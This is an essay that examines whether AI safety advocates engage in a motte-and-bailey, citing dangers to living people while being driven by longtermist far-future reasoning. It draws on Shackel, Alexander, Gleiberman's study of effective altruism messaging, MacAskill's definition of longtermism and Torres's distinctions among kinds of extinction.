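# Do AI safety advocates cite risks to living people while acting on far-future reasons? The motte-and-bailey charge

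## What the charge says and what would prove it

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many people in the field think such AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, and they campaign for money, research and laws to prevent one. Some critics accuse these advocates of talking publicly about the danger to people alive today while basing their priorities on the value of the far future.

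Suppose an advocate says on television that AI may kill everyone you know. The same week, she writes on a forum for people who share her concerns that most of what is at stake lies in the far future. Both remarks have real counterparts, though from different writers. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that if you are under about 50, AI with the wrong goals "might kill you and everyone you know". That same month, in *AI takeoff, longtermism vs. existential risk, and probability discounting*, the newsletter writers van der Merwe and Stafforini wrote that a "core idea" behind both terms in Alexander's title is that what ultimately matters lies mostly in the far future.

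The two remarks are compatible, since extinction next decade would kill the television audience and prevent whatever would have come after them. So the accusation needs more than a pair of quotations, and critics often base it on the idea of a motte-and-bailey, named after a type of castle.

### Shackel's castle

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel, in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), named a way of arguing after the medieval motte-and-bailey castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, dark and damp but very hard to capture. The bailey is the pleasant land around it, where people want to live, protected by little more than a ditch. The inhabitants withdraw to the tower under heavy attack and return to the bailey when the attackers give up. In an argument, the bailey is the bold position someone wants to hold, and the motte is the dull but defensible one they retreat to when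 criticized.

Shackel was writing about postmodernists such as Michel Foucault, who declared that truth "is already power" but also defined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel replaced the word with that definition wherever it occurred, the radical thesis became ordinary remarks about social institutions. Defenders can answer attacks on the thesis by saying that Foucault meant only the ordinary remarks. Shackel thought this diagnosis "invariably fatal" to a doctrine, because people who know the doctrine can then see that it survived only because its defenders kept moving between the two positions.

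Shackel later corrected the many people who had started to call the motte-and-bailey a fallacy. It is a body of propositions, which he calls a doctrine, and not a bad argument. Its holders can use it to commit many fallacies, the crudest being to argue for the motte and then conclude the bailey. This matters for AI safety because the person who discusses AI risk on television and the person who discusses it on a forum are usually different people, and neither commits a fallacy by saying something different from the other. On Shackel's account, a critic may still fault both, provided that they profess the same doctrine and one advances the bailey while the other's defence of the motte protects it from criticism. A computer scientist who fears AI but has no opinion about the far future doesn't meet that condition.

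The term reached a wide audience through Alexander. According to a passage quoted in Malcolm Pollack's *Motte And Bailey* (2014), he had described the same tactic in social-justice movements, and a reader then pointed him to Shackel's paper. Alexander's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) gives a clearer account, and one of its examples is close to this report's topic. Some people predict a technological "singularity" with certainty, arguing that the word just means a time when technology has become unimaginably different. The rest of the time they use it to mean an intelligence explosion, a specific scenario that needs much more evidence.

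Alexander also saw how the accusation could go wrong. The opposite fault is "weak-manning", where a critic attacks a real but unusually foolish opponent as if he represented the whole group. Defenders can then keep accusing critics of choosing the silliest version of the view, while critics keep accusing defenders of choosing the safest. Alexander's remedy was to drop the disputed word and state the exact proposition under debate.

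The motte-and-bailey comparison fits AI safety imperfectly. Many people think "AI may kill everyone you know" is false, so it isn't a truism. It is modest only in its moral assumptions, since a listener doesn't need a theory of our duties to distant generations to agree that the death of everyone she knows would be terrible. Shackel's postmodernists make the bold claim freely and retreat to the modest one when someone attacks, whereas critics of AI safety mostly allege that advocates make the modest claim to a large audience and the bold one to a small audience. For example, in *Selling "longtermism"* (2022), Émile Torres, a former longtermist, accused the movement of relying on marketing and public relations.

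### Effective altruism

That movement grew out of effective altruism, which tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Effective altruism supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile account, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) traces effective altruism to the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill and says it first concentrated on global poverty and on animals in factory farms. For Alexander, in *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions*, the core is a commitment to give away a regular share of one's income, traditionally 10%, and to make it go as far as possible. Speculation about an AI apocalypse is built on top of that core, and a critic can reject it and still accept the more basic assumptions. According to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, in 2016 Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's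 main funder, made AI safety a priority area, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours called existential risk from AI the world's most pressing problem. Global health was still Open Philanthropy's largest area in 2022, with advanced AI a closer second than before, according to *EA is more than longtermism*, a forum post from that year.

Effective altruism also faces a motte-and-bailey charge. A reader commenting under *In defence of effective altruism* (2023), on the blog Crooked Timber, called it "a classical motte-and-bailey" with one interpretation that is sensible and banal. Alexander half concedes the point in a joke. When his imaginary critic accuses him of "a sneaky equivocation thing", he replies "You caught me", then asks whether the critic gives 10% to the poor. The alleged retreat in that dispute is from AI to ordinary charity. The charge about AI safety concerns a retreat from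 future generations to people now alive, and someone could be guilty of either without the other.

### Whose lives, and which disasters

Longtermism comes in two strengths. In a reply to Alexander's 2022 post, MacAskill defined longtermism as the view that protecting future generations should be *a* key moral priority today. Strong longtermism makes it *the* key moral priority. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) draw the same distinction in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* and call the milder version "weak". Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, also use "longtermism" for the milder version. Thornley's *Summary* of a paper by Greaves and MacAskill presents the strong view as the claim that what matters most about anything we do now is how it affects the far future. The difference between "a" and "the" matters a good deal when a critic looks for hidden reasons. A person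 for whom future generations are one key priority may have living people as another. If so, she is giving one of her real reasons when she cites risks to living people on television.

An extinction risk is a risk that humanity dies out. Existential risk is a wider category, which *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) applied to outcomes that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) gives examples in which people survive: a nuclear war that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. People often blur the two terms. Van der Merwe and Stafforini suspected that Alexander meant only extinction when he recommended "existential risk" as the better label, and Schmidt and Barrett avoid the phrase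 because it "often causes confusion".

The television remark mentions only living people, and some moral theories, called person-affecting views, come close to doing the same. *The Person Affecting Restriction* (Arrhenius 2009) discusses their slogan form, that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better *for someone*. Someone who is never conceived loses nothing, so on this view extinction does not wrong the billions who would otherwise have lived. Most future people who will exist are left out too, for a reason Bostrom explains in a footnote. Any action with a large effect on the future changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, so different choices lead to different people, and the action usually makes no particular future person better or worse off. In practice, that leaves the interests of people who already exist. An advocate can appeal to those interests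 on television without holding a person-affecting view, since she only has to think that living people count.

Present harms differ from future risks to people now alive, such as an AI disaster that could kill them. When critics told AFP, in *The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate* (2023), that an obsession with extinction distracts from "real problems", the examples were data theft and biased algorithms, which already affect people. Someone can reject longtermism altogether and still put a future AI disaster ahead of biased algorithms, and someone else can care about both. AlgorithmWatch, for instance, works on current and near-term problems, and its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making superhuman AI the sole focus.

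### A near risk with distant costs

Much of the confusion comes from treating the date of a disaster as the date of its harms. Alexander relied on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Both dates fall within the lifetimes of most of his readers, which is why *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, an article in the newsletter Slow Boring, could point out that the self-described longtermists who worry about AI are worried about "large, short-term risks".

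On a longtermist's reckoning, almost all the loss from an AI catastrophe would come after the event itself. Schmidt and Barrett report Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that about 10¹⁴ people can be expected to live in future if humanity stays on Earth, roughly 10,000 for every person now alive. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for scenarios with space settlement or digital minds run from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴⁵. Schmidt and Barrett advise treating the estimates with great caution. Even on the lowest one, if AI killed everyone in 2035, the roughly eight billion people killed would make up less than one in ten thousand of the lives lost. Greaves says of existential catastrophes in general that most of the lost value is spread across the whole of the future.

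Bostrom argued that if all those possible lives count equally, delaying the settlement of galaxies by decades matters very little compared with never settling them, because galaxies last for billions of years. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. He then repeated the argument for a person-affecting utilitarian, assuming that nobody alive at the time would live long enough to benefit from space settlement. Extinction would then cut short the lives of six billion people by perhaps 40 years on average. That put it in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, "a very important but not completely dominating concern".

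Both calculations assume the same date for the disaster. They differ only in whose losses they count, and therefore in how much else we should give up to prevent it. So even if AI could kill us soon, an advocate's reasoning may still depend on longtermism, and an advocate who talks about the far future may still think the disaster could come soon.

### Three claims inside one accusation

The motte-and-bailey charge combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

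1. The motive claim: advocates' main reasons differ from the reasons they give.
2. The support claim: the reasons they give do not justify the priority or the policy they ask for.
3. The deception claim: their audience is misled about something that matters to it.

Evidence for the motive claim would come from what advocates and their funders write for one another, and from what they do when concern for living people and concern for the future favour different actions. The motive claim is the easiest of the claims to make plausible and the least damaging by itself. Suppose a councillor wants cycle lanes mainly because of climate change but talks to residents about road deaths. Her motives are mixed, like those of most people in politics, but her argument is sound if the lanes would save enough lives to justify their cost.

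A true motte-and-bailey needs the support claim, because the motte must be insufficient to justify the bailey. If the danger to living people is enough to justify what the advocate wants, she can rest her case on it alone, and the far future is a further reason that she happens to find weightier. Advocates offer this defence when they make the separability claim, that one can have sufficient reason to prioritise AI catastrophe without accepting longtermism. If the danger is not enough, an advocate who wins agreement on it and treats that as agreement to her whole programme has made the move Shackel described.

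Alexander illustrated how this could happen with made-up numbers. One project will certainly lift a billion people out of poverty, and another has a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both projects are worth 100 million lives, and someone who counts only the living has no reason to prefer either. If 10¹⁴ future people also count, the 1% chance is worth a trillion lives, ten thousand times as much as the poverty project. A campaigner who demanded that all the money go to preventing war but mentioned only the 10 billion would be giving a true reason that doesn't justify her demand. Alexander had to contrive the example to get a conflict, and he doubted that such choices often arise in practice. Whether they arise for AI depends on the size of the risk and on how much a given sum of money reduces it.

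The answer matters even to people who never cared about the rhetoric. Tom Barnes wrote in a forum post (*Tom Barnes's Quick takes*) that if the case for working on global catastrophes succeeds only on longtermist grounds, and longtermism is false, impartial altruists should move to causes that help the current generation.

Whether AI safety deserves priority and whether AI should be slowed down also need separate tests, because a reason can be strong enough to justify spending on safety without justifying a slowdown, and may even favour speeding up. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of existing people, says so openly, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, since advanced AI might also save those people from ageing and disease. A commenter on the LessWrong version predicted that others would quote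 the paper in a "motte-and-bailey way", citing a narrow calculation to support a general enthusiasm for speed. (The commenter called the careful calculation the bailey, but in standard usage it would be the motte.) The charge can therefore also be made against people who want AI sooner.

Testing the deception claim requires knowing what advocates told people, what those people took them to mean, and whether they would have acted differently had they known what the advocates left out. The claim can hold even where the support claim fails. For example, a sound argument may persuade a donor to give money to protect her children from AI, and she may later learn that the recipients will spend it on the far future whenever the two aims diverge. She would have wanted to know that before she gave.

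## The critics' case: one message for the public, another among insiders

The critics' strongest argument is about how effective altruists have chosen their public message in the past. In the 2010s some influential effective altruists wrote that newcomers should hear about saving lives in poor countries, while committed members could discuss existential risk. In 2022 prominent members were debating which description of the danger from AI would persuade the most people. The critics think that if a movement has picked its public reasons for their appeal before, listeners should be slow to trust the reasons it gives about AI.

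Most of the evidence for the earlier habit comes from *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023) by Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp. Gleiberman wanted to explain why journalists and academics were so surprised that a movement known for malaria nets was worrying about AI. She argued that AI and existential risk had been central to effective altruism from the start, "hidden in plain sight", whereas they usually concluded that the movement had drifted. In her account, outsiders had read only what the movement wrote for them.

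### One vocabulary for two audiences

Gleiberman spent four years reading effective altruists' online discussions without joining in. She collected over 12,000 documents and analysed 4,836 of them. About a quarter came from three forums: the EA Forum, LessWrong, and Felicifia, a utilitarian site defunct since 2014. The rest included organisations' websites, leaders' blogs, grant databases, podcasts and articles for the general public. She used web archives to recover deleted pages. She did not interview members, because she expected them to be less candid with her than with one another, and she stayed out of private channels.

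She distinguishes "public-facing" effective altruism, which encourages giving to charities that help the global poor, from "core" effective altruism, which is mostly about AI and existential risk. The early history supports her on timing. Toby Ord was already a researcher at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when he thought of Giving What We Can in 2007. Its members pledged at least 10% of their income to fight poverty in developing countries. Nick Beckstead, who co-founded its first American chapter, talked to the press about poverty while working on a dissertation called *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*.

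How could one movement be about poverty to some people and about AI to others? Gleiberman's answer is that its favourite phrases had two meanings. Her main concept, "tactical polyvalence", comes from Foucault, the same philosopher whose use of the word "truth" Shackel was complaining about. It means reusing one formula for contrary purposes. She gives a long list of examples, including these:

| Phrase | For the public | Among core members |
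| --- | --- | --- |
| Impartiality | People matter wherever they live | People matter whenever they live |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials of aid programmes | Calculations from subjective probabilities |
| Openness to unusual ideas | Deworming pills may do more for schooling than books | AI safety may do more good than fighting poverty |
| The most effective charities | Providers of bed nets and cash grants | AI safety organisations and think tanks |

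Gleiberman calls the shared phrases a "credibility bridge". A newcomer learns to trust the movement's reasoning about malaria, then hears the same phrases in an argument about AI.

The philosopher Peter Singer's argument for impartiality, for example, is that if you would save a child drowning in front of you, you should also help one dying far away. Core members extend this argument from distance in space to distance in time. The extension is a real argument, but it needs the further premise that we have duties to people who don't yet exist, which some people reject. A recruiter who relies on the word "impartial" to get a recruit past that premise, instead of stating it so she can judge it, is equivocating.

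Gleiberman thinks recruits are mostly "being indoctrinated into a belief system", but the members she quotes offer mixed evidence. One took several years to accept the case for existential risk and "never felt duped or bait-and-switched". Another felt "a vague obligation" to join in with longtermism, partly because all the smart effective altruists he trusted seemed to believe it.

### The funnel

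In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA Forum, described its work as moving people through the stages of a marketing-style funnel: audience, followers, participants, contributors, core and leadership. The funnel runs from people who have read an article or a popular book about giving to people who plan their careers around the movement's ideas. A 2019 guide advised that getting a few people all the way through mattered more than getting everyone to the next stage. According to the movement's 2017 survey, newcomers typically started with poverty as their cause, and AI seemed more appealing "with time and further exposure".

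Gleiberman's funnel is more troubling than a political party's or church's wish for more committed supporters, which nobody finds sinister, because of what some members wrote about it. In 2011 a high-school student asked on Felicifia why the careers organisation that became 80,000 Hours always talked about "lives saved". A pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can answered that this was exactly right, and that the organisation should "talk about lives saved with their public face", let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk, and send resources there if an excellent opportunity arose.

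Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. In 2013 he wrote that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only because it raised visibility and brought people into "the actual plot". Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, wrote in 2015 that even their supporters should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

Other members objected to this. The blogger Ozy Brennan complained in 2017 that people who gave only to MIRI were writing introductions full of poverty examples, and urged them to name the cause they actually thought best. Jan Kulveit, who runs a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, agreed with the focus on the far future but was uneasy about how he had learned of it. He wrote that, with some exaggeration, the arrangement resembled "a conspiracy or a church", with digestible ideas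 on the outside and very different ones further in. A former employee of one organisation had heard people say, with a "wink, nod", that poverty was just a way to attract newcomers.

These quotations are good evidence for the motive claim, at least about the people who wrote them. Those people advised leading with one cause because it was easy to accept, while they cared more about another.

### What a collection of quotations can prove

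Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher writing for Techdirt, drew a much stronger conclusion from largely the same quotations. She called effective altruism a Trojan horse and wrote that its founders had planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. She added some material of her own, including a community organiser's impression that his careers adviser at 80,000 Hours had "a hidden agenda" to push him towards AI. She also quoted a 2012 comment in which MacAskill wrote that if you take the arguments about existential risk seriously, preventing it dwarfs alleviating poverty.

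MacAskill's comment shows how he ranked the causes, but not that he planned to hide the ranking. He posted it on LessWrong, where anyone could read it, in the year the movement formally launched, and he also wrote there that saving a life in the developing world was still a good thing to do. The most explicit advice to say one thing and prepare for another came from the pseudonymous leader on Felicifia, and neither Yudkowsky nor Alexander founded effective altruism. If Open Philanthropy was still spending more on global health than on anything else in 2022, the poverty work was not just bait.

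Sarah Constantin had already faced a similar difficulty with her post "EA Has A Lying Problem". In *response to criticism* (2017), she explained that she had quoted some effective altruists, interpreted the attitude behind the quotations, and claimed that they revealed a pervasive problem. Even if every quotation is accurate, an argument like this can fail because the interpretation is wrong or because the problem isn't pervasive.

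One of Gleiberman's interpretations fails. Oliver Habryka, who helped manage a fund for long-term causes, wrote in 2021 that his "primary reason" for not wanting the movement to focus entirely on longtermism was that this would "violate some implicit promises" to the outside world. Gleiberman presents this as his "only reason" and describes it as a wish to preserve the public's perception of the movement, an interpretation Weiss-Blatt repeats. But wanting to keep a promise is different from wanting to look good, and Habryka's remark suggests he thought the early emphasis on poverty had created real obligations.

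The size of Gleiberman's collection, 4,836 documents, does not show that the attitude was pervasive. She gave priority to posts by leaders and core members, posts that moderators had recommended, and posts about outreach and how to talk about effective altruism. That is a sensible way to study a movement's communication strategy, but it will turn up a lot of people being strategic about communication. Because her study was interpretive, she did not set out to count how many documents recommend keeping quiet about AI, how many object, and how many show no interest in the question. Her study does establish that the attitude existed among influential people.

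She also defines her groups in a way that protects her thesis. She treats effective altruism as essentially what its founders and leaders say it is, so she classes self-described effective altruists who care mainly about poverty as "grassroots" supporters who have mostly misunderstood the movement. She does acknowledge that some deeply involved members know all about the focus on AI and still put poverty first.

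The "inner" documents Gleiberman read were all public. This makes a secret conspiracy hard to believe, and Weiss-Blatt herself says the tactics were planned "in plain sight". It is a weaker defense against the charge of deception, because a donor who reads about malaria nets in a newspaper has no reason to search Felicifia and may never see information they would want.

One effective altruist who replied to the paper online granted the ambiguity and called it inherent in the idea, because "Do the most good with limited resources" is so broad that the conclusion depends on what assumptions you add. You may end up funding malaria nets if you assume that nobody can usefully influence the distant future, or working on AI safety if you assume that people can and that the distant future matters enormously. The same person conceded that this makes the movement awkward to describe, and pointed to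 a guide, also quoted by Gleiberman, that warns organisers not to mention only the popular causes.

This explains well how two such different programmes came to share a name without anyone plotting it, but not why Alexander recommended keeping quiet about one of them. Some people can exploit an ambiguity even if it arose innocently.

Gleiberman calls the two versions of the message a deliberate strategy, but she has "no doubt" that everyone working in the movement's name sincerely believes they are doing good. The two judgments are consistent, because people can mislead others for a cause they think is excellent.

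### A modest definition for a bold view

Torres makes a different kind of argument, about the word "longtermism." The main evidence is a forum post in which the movement's best-known philosopher discussed what the word should mean.

In *Longtermism*, MacAskill (2019) tried to settle the meaning of a term he had proposed two years earlier. He had originally defined it as the view now called strong longtermism. He wanted "longtermism" by itself to mean only a particular concern with making the long run go well, and kept "strong" and "very strong" for the bolder views.

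His main reason was that he thought much of the wider public, including policymakers and business leaders, would find the modest view attractive, whereas even people who held the bold view found it unintuitive. He expected "a lot of support" for a movement defined by the modest view and "a lot of pushback" against one defined by the bold view. He also thought "we'd achieve most of what we want to achieve" if people came to see the long run as one important priority and acted on it.

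Torres concludes that MacAskill chose the weaker definition "essentially, for marketing reasons". The post supports this as far as the choice of definition goes. MacAskill had other reasons too, such as avoiding the confusion around the term "effective altruism", but they were mostly reasons for having a clear definition. He chose the weaker definition over the stronger one because it had more appeal.

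The post does not support a charge of concealment, though. MacAskill gave the bolder views their own names so that people could tell which one someone was defending, whereas a motte-and-bailey is easier when one word covers them all. Some commenters asked him to weaken the definition further by dropping the claim that future people matter just as much as present ones. He declined because he wanted to exclude economists who discount the future by about 1.5% a year, a rate at which effects more than a few centuries away hardly count. He also considered the definition's appeal. He said he would be moved most by evidence that a weaker wording would win over many more people, and he cited a survey suggesting that his own was already popular.

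Torres also reports that MacAskill is most "sympathetic" to the bold view and thinks it "probably right". Neither phrase is in the post. In a comment below it, MacAskill said that strong longtermism seems correct if you accept certain assumptions about ethics and about our power to affect the future. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the paper by Greaves and MacAskill that Thornley summarised, is better evidence of what he believes. It describes short-run effects as "little more than tie-breakers" between options.

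Crary writes in a note that some longtermists defend the weaker doctrine in work for the public and champion the stronger one in scholarly writing. As an example, she contrasts MacAskill's popular book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) with this paper. The contrast is a side issue for her because she argues against both doctrines. She accepts that many longtermists are sincere, but says this is no defence of a movement that, in her view, lets the wealthy see themselves as saviours without challenging the systems that enriched them.

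This contrast is closer to Shackel's motte-and-bailey than anything in Gleiberman's study, because one author defends both positions under nearly the same name. To prove the charge, a critic would have to show that MacAskill treats agreement with the modest view as agreement with the bold one. His remark about achieving "most of what we want" comes nearest, because it shows him choosing a message by its results. But it also implies that the modest view is enough to justify most of what longtermists want done. If that is true, people who accept that view and act on it have not been tricked into much. A critic would have a stronger case about the things longtermists want that the modest view does not justify.

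Three years before Torres's article, an early commenter on the post warned that if people used "longtermism" loosely, they could answer doubts about a particular far-future project by retreating to the claim that future people matter equally. The commenter called this a motte-and-bailey style of argument.

Torres's other examples rely more on guesswork. *What We Owe the Future* says almost nothing about digital people, although they account for the largest of Greaves and MacAskill's population estimates. When asked about this on Reddit, MacAskill said he had wanted to discuss the topic but had run out of space, and he linked to a paper on it. Torres suspects he was afraid of sounding "too crazy-weird". He may have been, but the book's argument doesn't depend on digital people, since even the lowest estimate, which excludes them, is enormous. Torres also suspects, without offering evidence,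 that Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six because the figure is frightening enough to attract money without making the situation look hopeless.

There is a larger difficulty in applying any of this to AI, where advocates are accused of leaving the future out of their public case. MacAskill's book is openly about future generations, even in its title, and Torres was writing about a media campaign to promote longtermism to the public. Neither suggests an attempt to hide concern for the far future. At most, Torres and Crary show an author telling the public that the future matters a lot and telling philosophers that it matters most.

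### Where AI fits

Gleiberman's evidence has a similar limitation. She mainly documents a move from poverty to AI, but someone could lure a donor in with malaria nets and then be completely honest about why AI is dangerous.

Her categories make it hard to tell whether this happened. She regularly writes "AI-safety/x-risk/'longtermism'" as if it were one item, and when she accuses effective altruists of a "classic 'motte-and-bailey'", she treats that whole item as the bailey and "doing good" as the motte. Someone who works on AI safety only out of fear for their children would count as evidence for Gleiberman's thesis, even though their motive is evidence against the claim that AI safety advocates are really motivated by the far future.

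The older quotations also complicate the critics' case. In 2015 Yudkowsky argued that existential risk couldn't be the public face of effective altruism, and that putting AI there was "just shooting yourself in the foot". By 2023 he was calling in *Time* magazine for a complete shutdown of AI development. The early evidence can't show that insiders picked "AI may kill you" as an attractive cover story, because the insiders who worried about appearances thought it was an unattractive one. It is evidence that some of them were willing to choose a message by its effect, which gives critics a reason to check what they said later.

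Gleiberman discusses the reasons for AI safety in one passage, on the debate that followed Alexander's 2022 post. Alexander preferred the label "existential risk" because it doesn't require listeners to accept any controversial philosophy, and he doubted that the choice often affects practice. MacAskill replied that the movement should promote "a diversity of memes that we believe", see which ones caught on, and use whichever suited the person and the context. Gleiberman takes this reply as evidence that "x-risk" and "longtermism" are "two sides of the same coin", and that the aim was always to find "whatever messaging works best in a given context" for outcomes that the leaders had already chosen.

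This is Gleiberman's most relevant evidence, and it shows MacAskill choosing between reasons by their effect on the audience. But he restricted the choice to ideas "that we believe". A doctor who wants patients to stop smoking may talk to one about cancer and to another about money, and be sincere with both. Gleiberman also sees it as a sign of a façade that both reasons support the same activities. Two good reasons could do that too, so the overlap doesn't show which explanation is right. MacAskill had offered the innocent explanation in his 2019 post, where he noted that you can care a great deal about existential risk without caring much about the long term, if you think the danger this century is high and we can do a lot to reduce it.

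A more moderate criticism avoids the question of motives. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), which sets out AlgorithmWatch's position, argues that future people matter but that longtermist methods make it impossible to weigh anything else against them. If you multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future lives, no present concern can compete, including human rights violations. The paper calls the result an "illusion of neutrality". Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, so putting it first looks uncontroversial, and the assumptions that put it ahead of everything else go unnoticed.

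This version of the charge is that advocates' stated reason doesn't support their priority, which can be true without a hidden agenda or a private forum. A sincere advocate could win agreement that extinction is bad and then, without noticing, rely on future lives to explain why preventing it should come before protecting people from discriminatory algorithms. Unlike most of Gleiberman's material, this charge is directly about AI.

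This criticism works only against people whose priorities depend on multiplying a small probability by a vast number of future lives. Loi and colleagues describe the extinction events in question as having a low probability, yet one estimate they cite gives AI about a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070. If that catastrophe killed everyone, a 5% chance would amount to an average of about 400 million deaths among the eight billion people now alive, before counting future generations. Loi and colleagues would answer that the 5% is a personal judgement about something unprecedented, and that no one should set policy by it. That is a serious objection, but it applies equally to the warning about risks to living people and to the argument from the far future.

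## The claim that "extinction" means something else to advocates

Torres also argues that the word "extinction" misleads the public, because many leading advocates don't use it to mean the end of our species. This argument would apply even to advocates who never mention future generations.

The argument is about a sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published on 30 May 2023. The sentence called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to become a global priority, alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the lead signatories were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, followed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

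Supporters and critics of the statement mostly took "extinction" in its ordinary sense. The newsletter *AI #14* called the statement "one very good sentence" and listed it as a petition warning that AI "Might Kill Everyone". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) disputed the priority given to extinction and argued that the people who control a technology are usually more dangerous than the technology. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) suggested that company heads liked the statement because it was too vague to limit what they did next.

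Twelve days later, Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, wrote that the statement "conceals a secret".

### Three kinds of extinction

Torres distinguishes three outcomes:

- **Terminal extinction:** *Homo sapiens* dies out forever.
- **Final extinction:** *Homo sapiens* dies out forever and leaves no successors.
- **Normative extinction:** we have successors, but they lack something they ought to have.

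A successor is anything that comes after us, such as a genetically engineered species or a population of intelligent machines. It might lack consciousness, as it would if machines replaced us and behaved exactly as we do but felt nothing. Many of the people Torres criticises would say such a world had no value, so leaving it to those machines would be as bad as leaving it to nobody.

Torres claims that advocates care only about final and normative extinction, and would call it progress if our species vanished after handing over to conscious and admirable successors. The public, on this account, takes a warning about "extinction" as a promise to protect *Homo sapiens*.

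The definitions sort some possible futures like this:

| What happens | Terminal | Final | Normative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pandemic kills everyone | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI that wants only paperclips kills everyone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conscious, admirable AIs kill everyone | Yes | No | No |
| Humans dwindle peacefully and admirable successors take over | Yes | No | No |
| Humans live on beside admirable successors | No | No | No |

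If Torres is right about what advocates care about, they and the public disagree only where admirable successors replace us.

### When a misaligned AI kills everyone

Advocates mostly warn about a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers wanted. In the standard cartoon version, someone tells a very powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills us all because it can use the atoms in our bodies.

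Torres classifies this example as terminal extinction, because our species is gone, but not as final extinction, because the AI survives and counts as our successor, in "a technological case of parricide". It is also normative extinction, because a universe of paperclips contains nothing worth having. Someone who doesn't accept a paperclip machine as a successor would classify the case as final extinction and be just as keen to prevent it.

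In this case, the advocates want to prevent the same event as the public, and anyone who stops it saves the lives of the people who heard the warning. Torres nearly says so in *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, a Truthdig article also from 2023. Torres tells readers not to care about "existential risk" in the technical sense, which concerns humanity's long-term potential, but says "of course you should" care about AI killing every human on Earth, because you, your family and your friends would die. Torres objects there that nobody has plausibly explained how an AI could do it. If that is right, the warning is false, but the advocates may still mean "extinction" in the ordinary sense.

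The surviving point concerns motive. Torres writes that if a misaligned AI killed us next year, the "great tragedy" for these advocates would be the loss of the glorious future, not the loss of our species. The peer-reviewed restatement, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025), makes this point in better terms by separating Going Extinct, the process in which people suffer and die, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that the suffering and early deaths would be bad, which Torres calls the "consensus view". "Equivalence views" hold that nothing else about extinction is bad. "Further-loss views" hold that Being Extinct is bad too, perhaps because of all the happy lives that never happen.

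Torres quotes a clear example of a further-loss view from Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage. They wrote that billions of painful deaths would be "one very bad thing" about extinction but "by far, not the worst thing". The worst thing, in their view, is that there would be no future generations. This is good evidence for the motive claim about those three.

Singer and his co-authors count the deaths as very bad and then add a larger loss, which is also evidence against the 2023 article's claim that within this worldview avoiding final and normative extinction is "the only thing that matters". Singer, who Torres believes has since moved away from longtermism, argued in Common Dreams (2021) that we should reduce the risk of extinction in ways that also help people living now and in the near future.

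Torres had also given a different explanation of the signatures on the day the statement came out. HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023) reports a Twitter post in which Torres said the elite care about extinction because it would directly affect them, whereas lesser harms fall on marginalised people. The two explanations might fit different signatories. But someone who signs because AI might kill him has the same reason for concern as an ordinary newspaper reader, and means the same thing by "extinction".

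### When successors replace us

Torres's argument is stronger when applied to the replacement of humans. The 2025 paper points out that two people can both say "human extinction should be avoided" while their agreement is "merely superficial". Greaves and MacAskill, for example, use "human" to cover any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. If an AI with that moral status counted as our descendant and killed all eight billion of us, "human extinction" in their sense would not have occurred.

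Torres accepts, though, that someone using the wide definition may still call those eight billion deaths a horrible catastrophe. The definition alone therefore doesn't show that advocates would stand by while worthy machines killed everyone. To show that, Torres would need evidence of their attitude to the killing.

The strongest supporters of replacing humanity in the 2023 article are not the people warning about extinction. The roboticist Hans Moravec "cheerfully" concluded that the human race was in its last century, but he wrote before most of this movement existed. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, thought digital life was the desirable next step and worried that "AI paranoia" would delay it. The philosopher Derek Shiller comes closest to supporting Torres's argument, since he worked for a charity aligned with effective altruism. He made what he called a "speculative argument" for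 engineering our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives could use the planet's resources.

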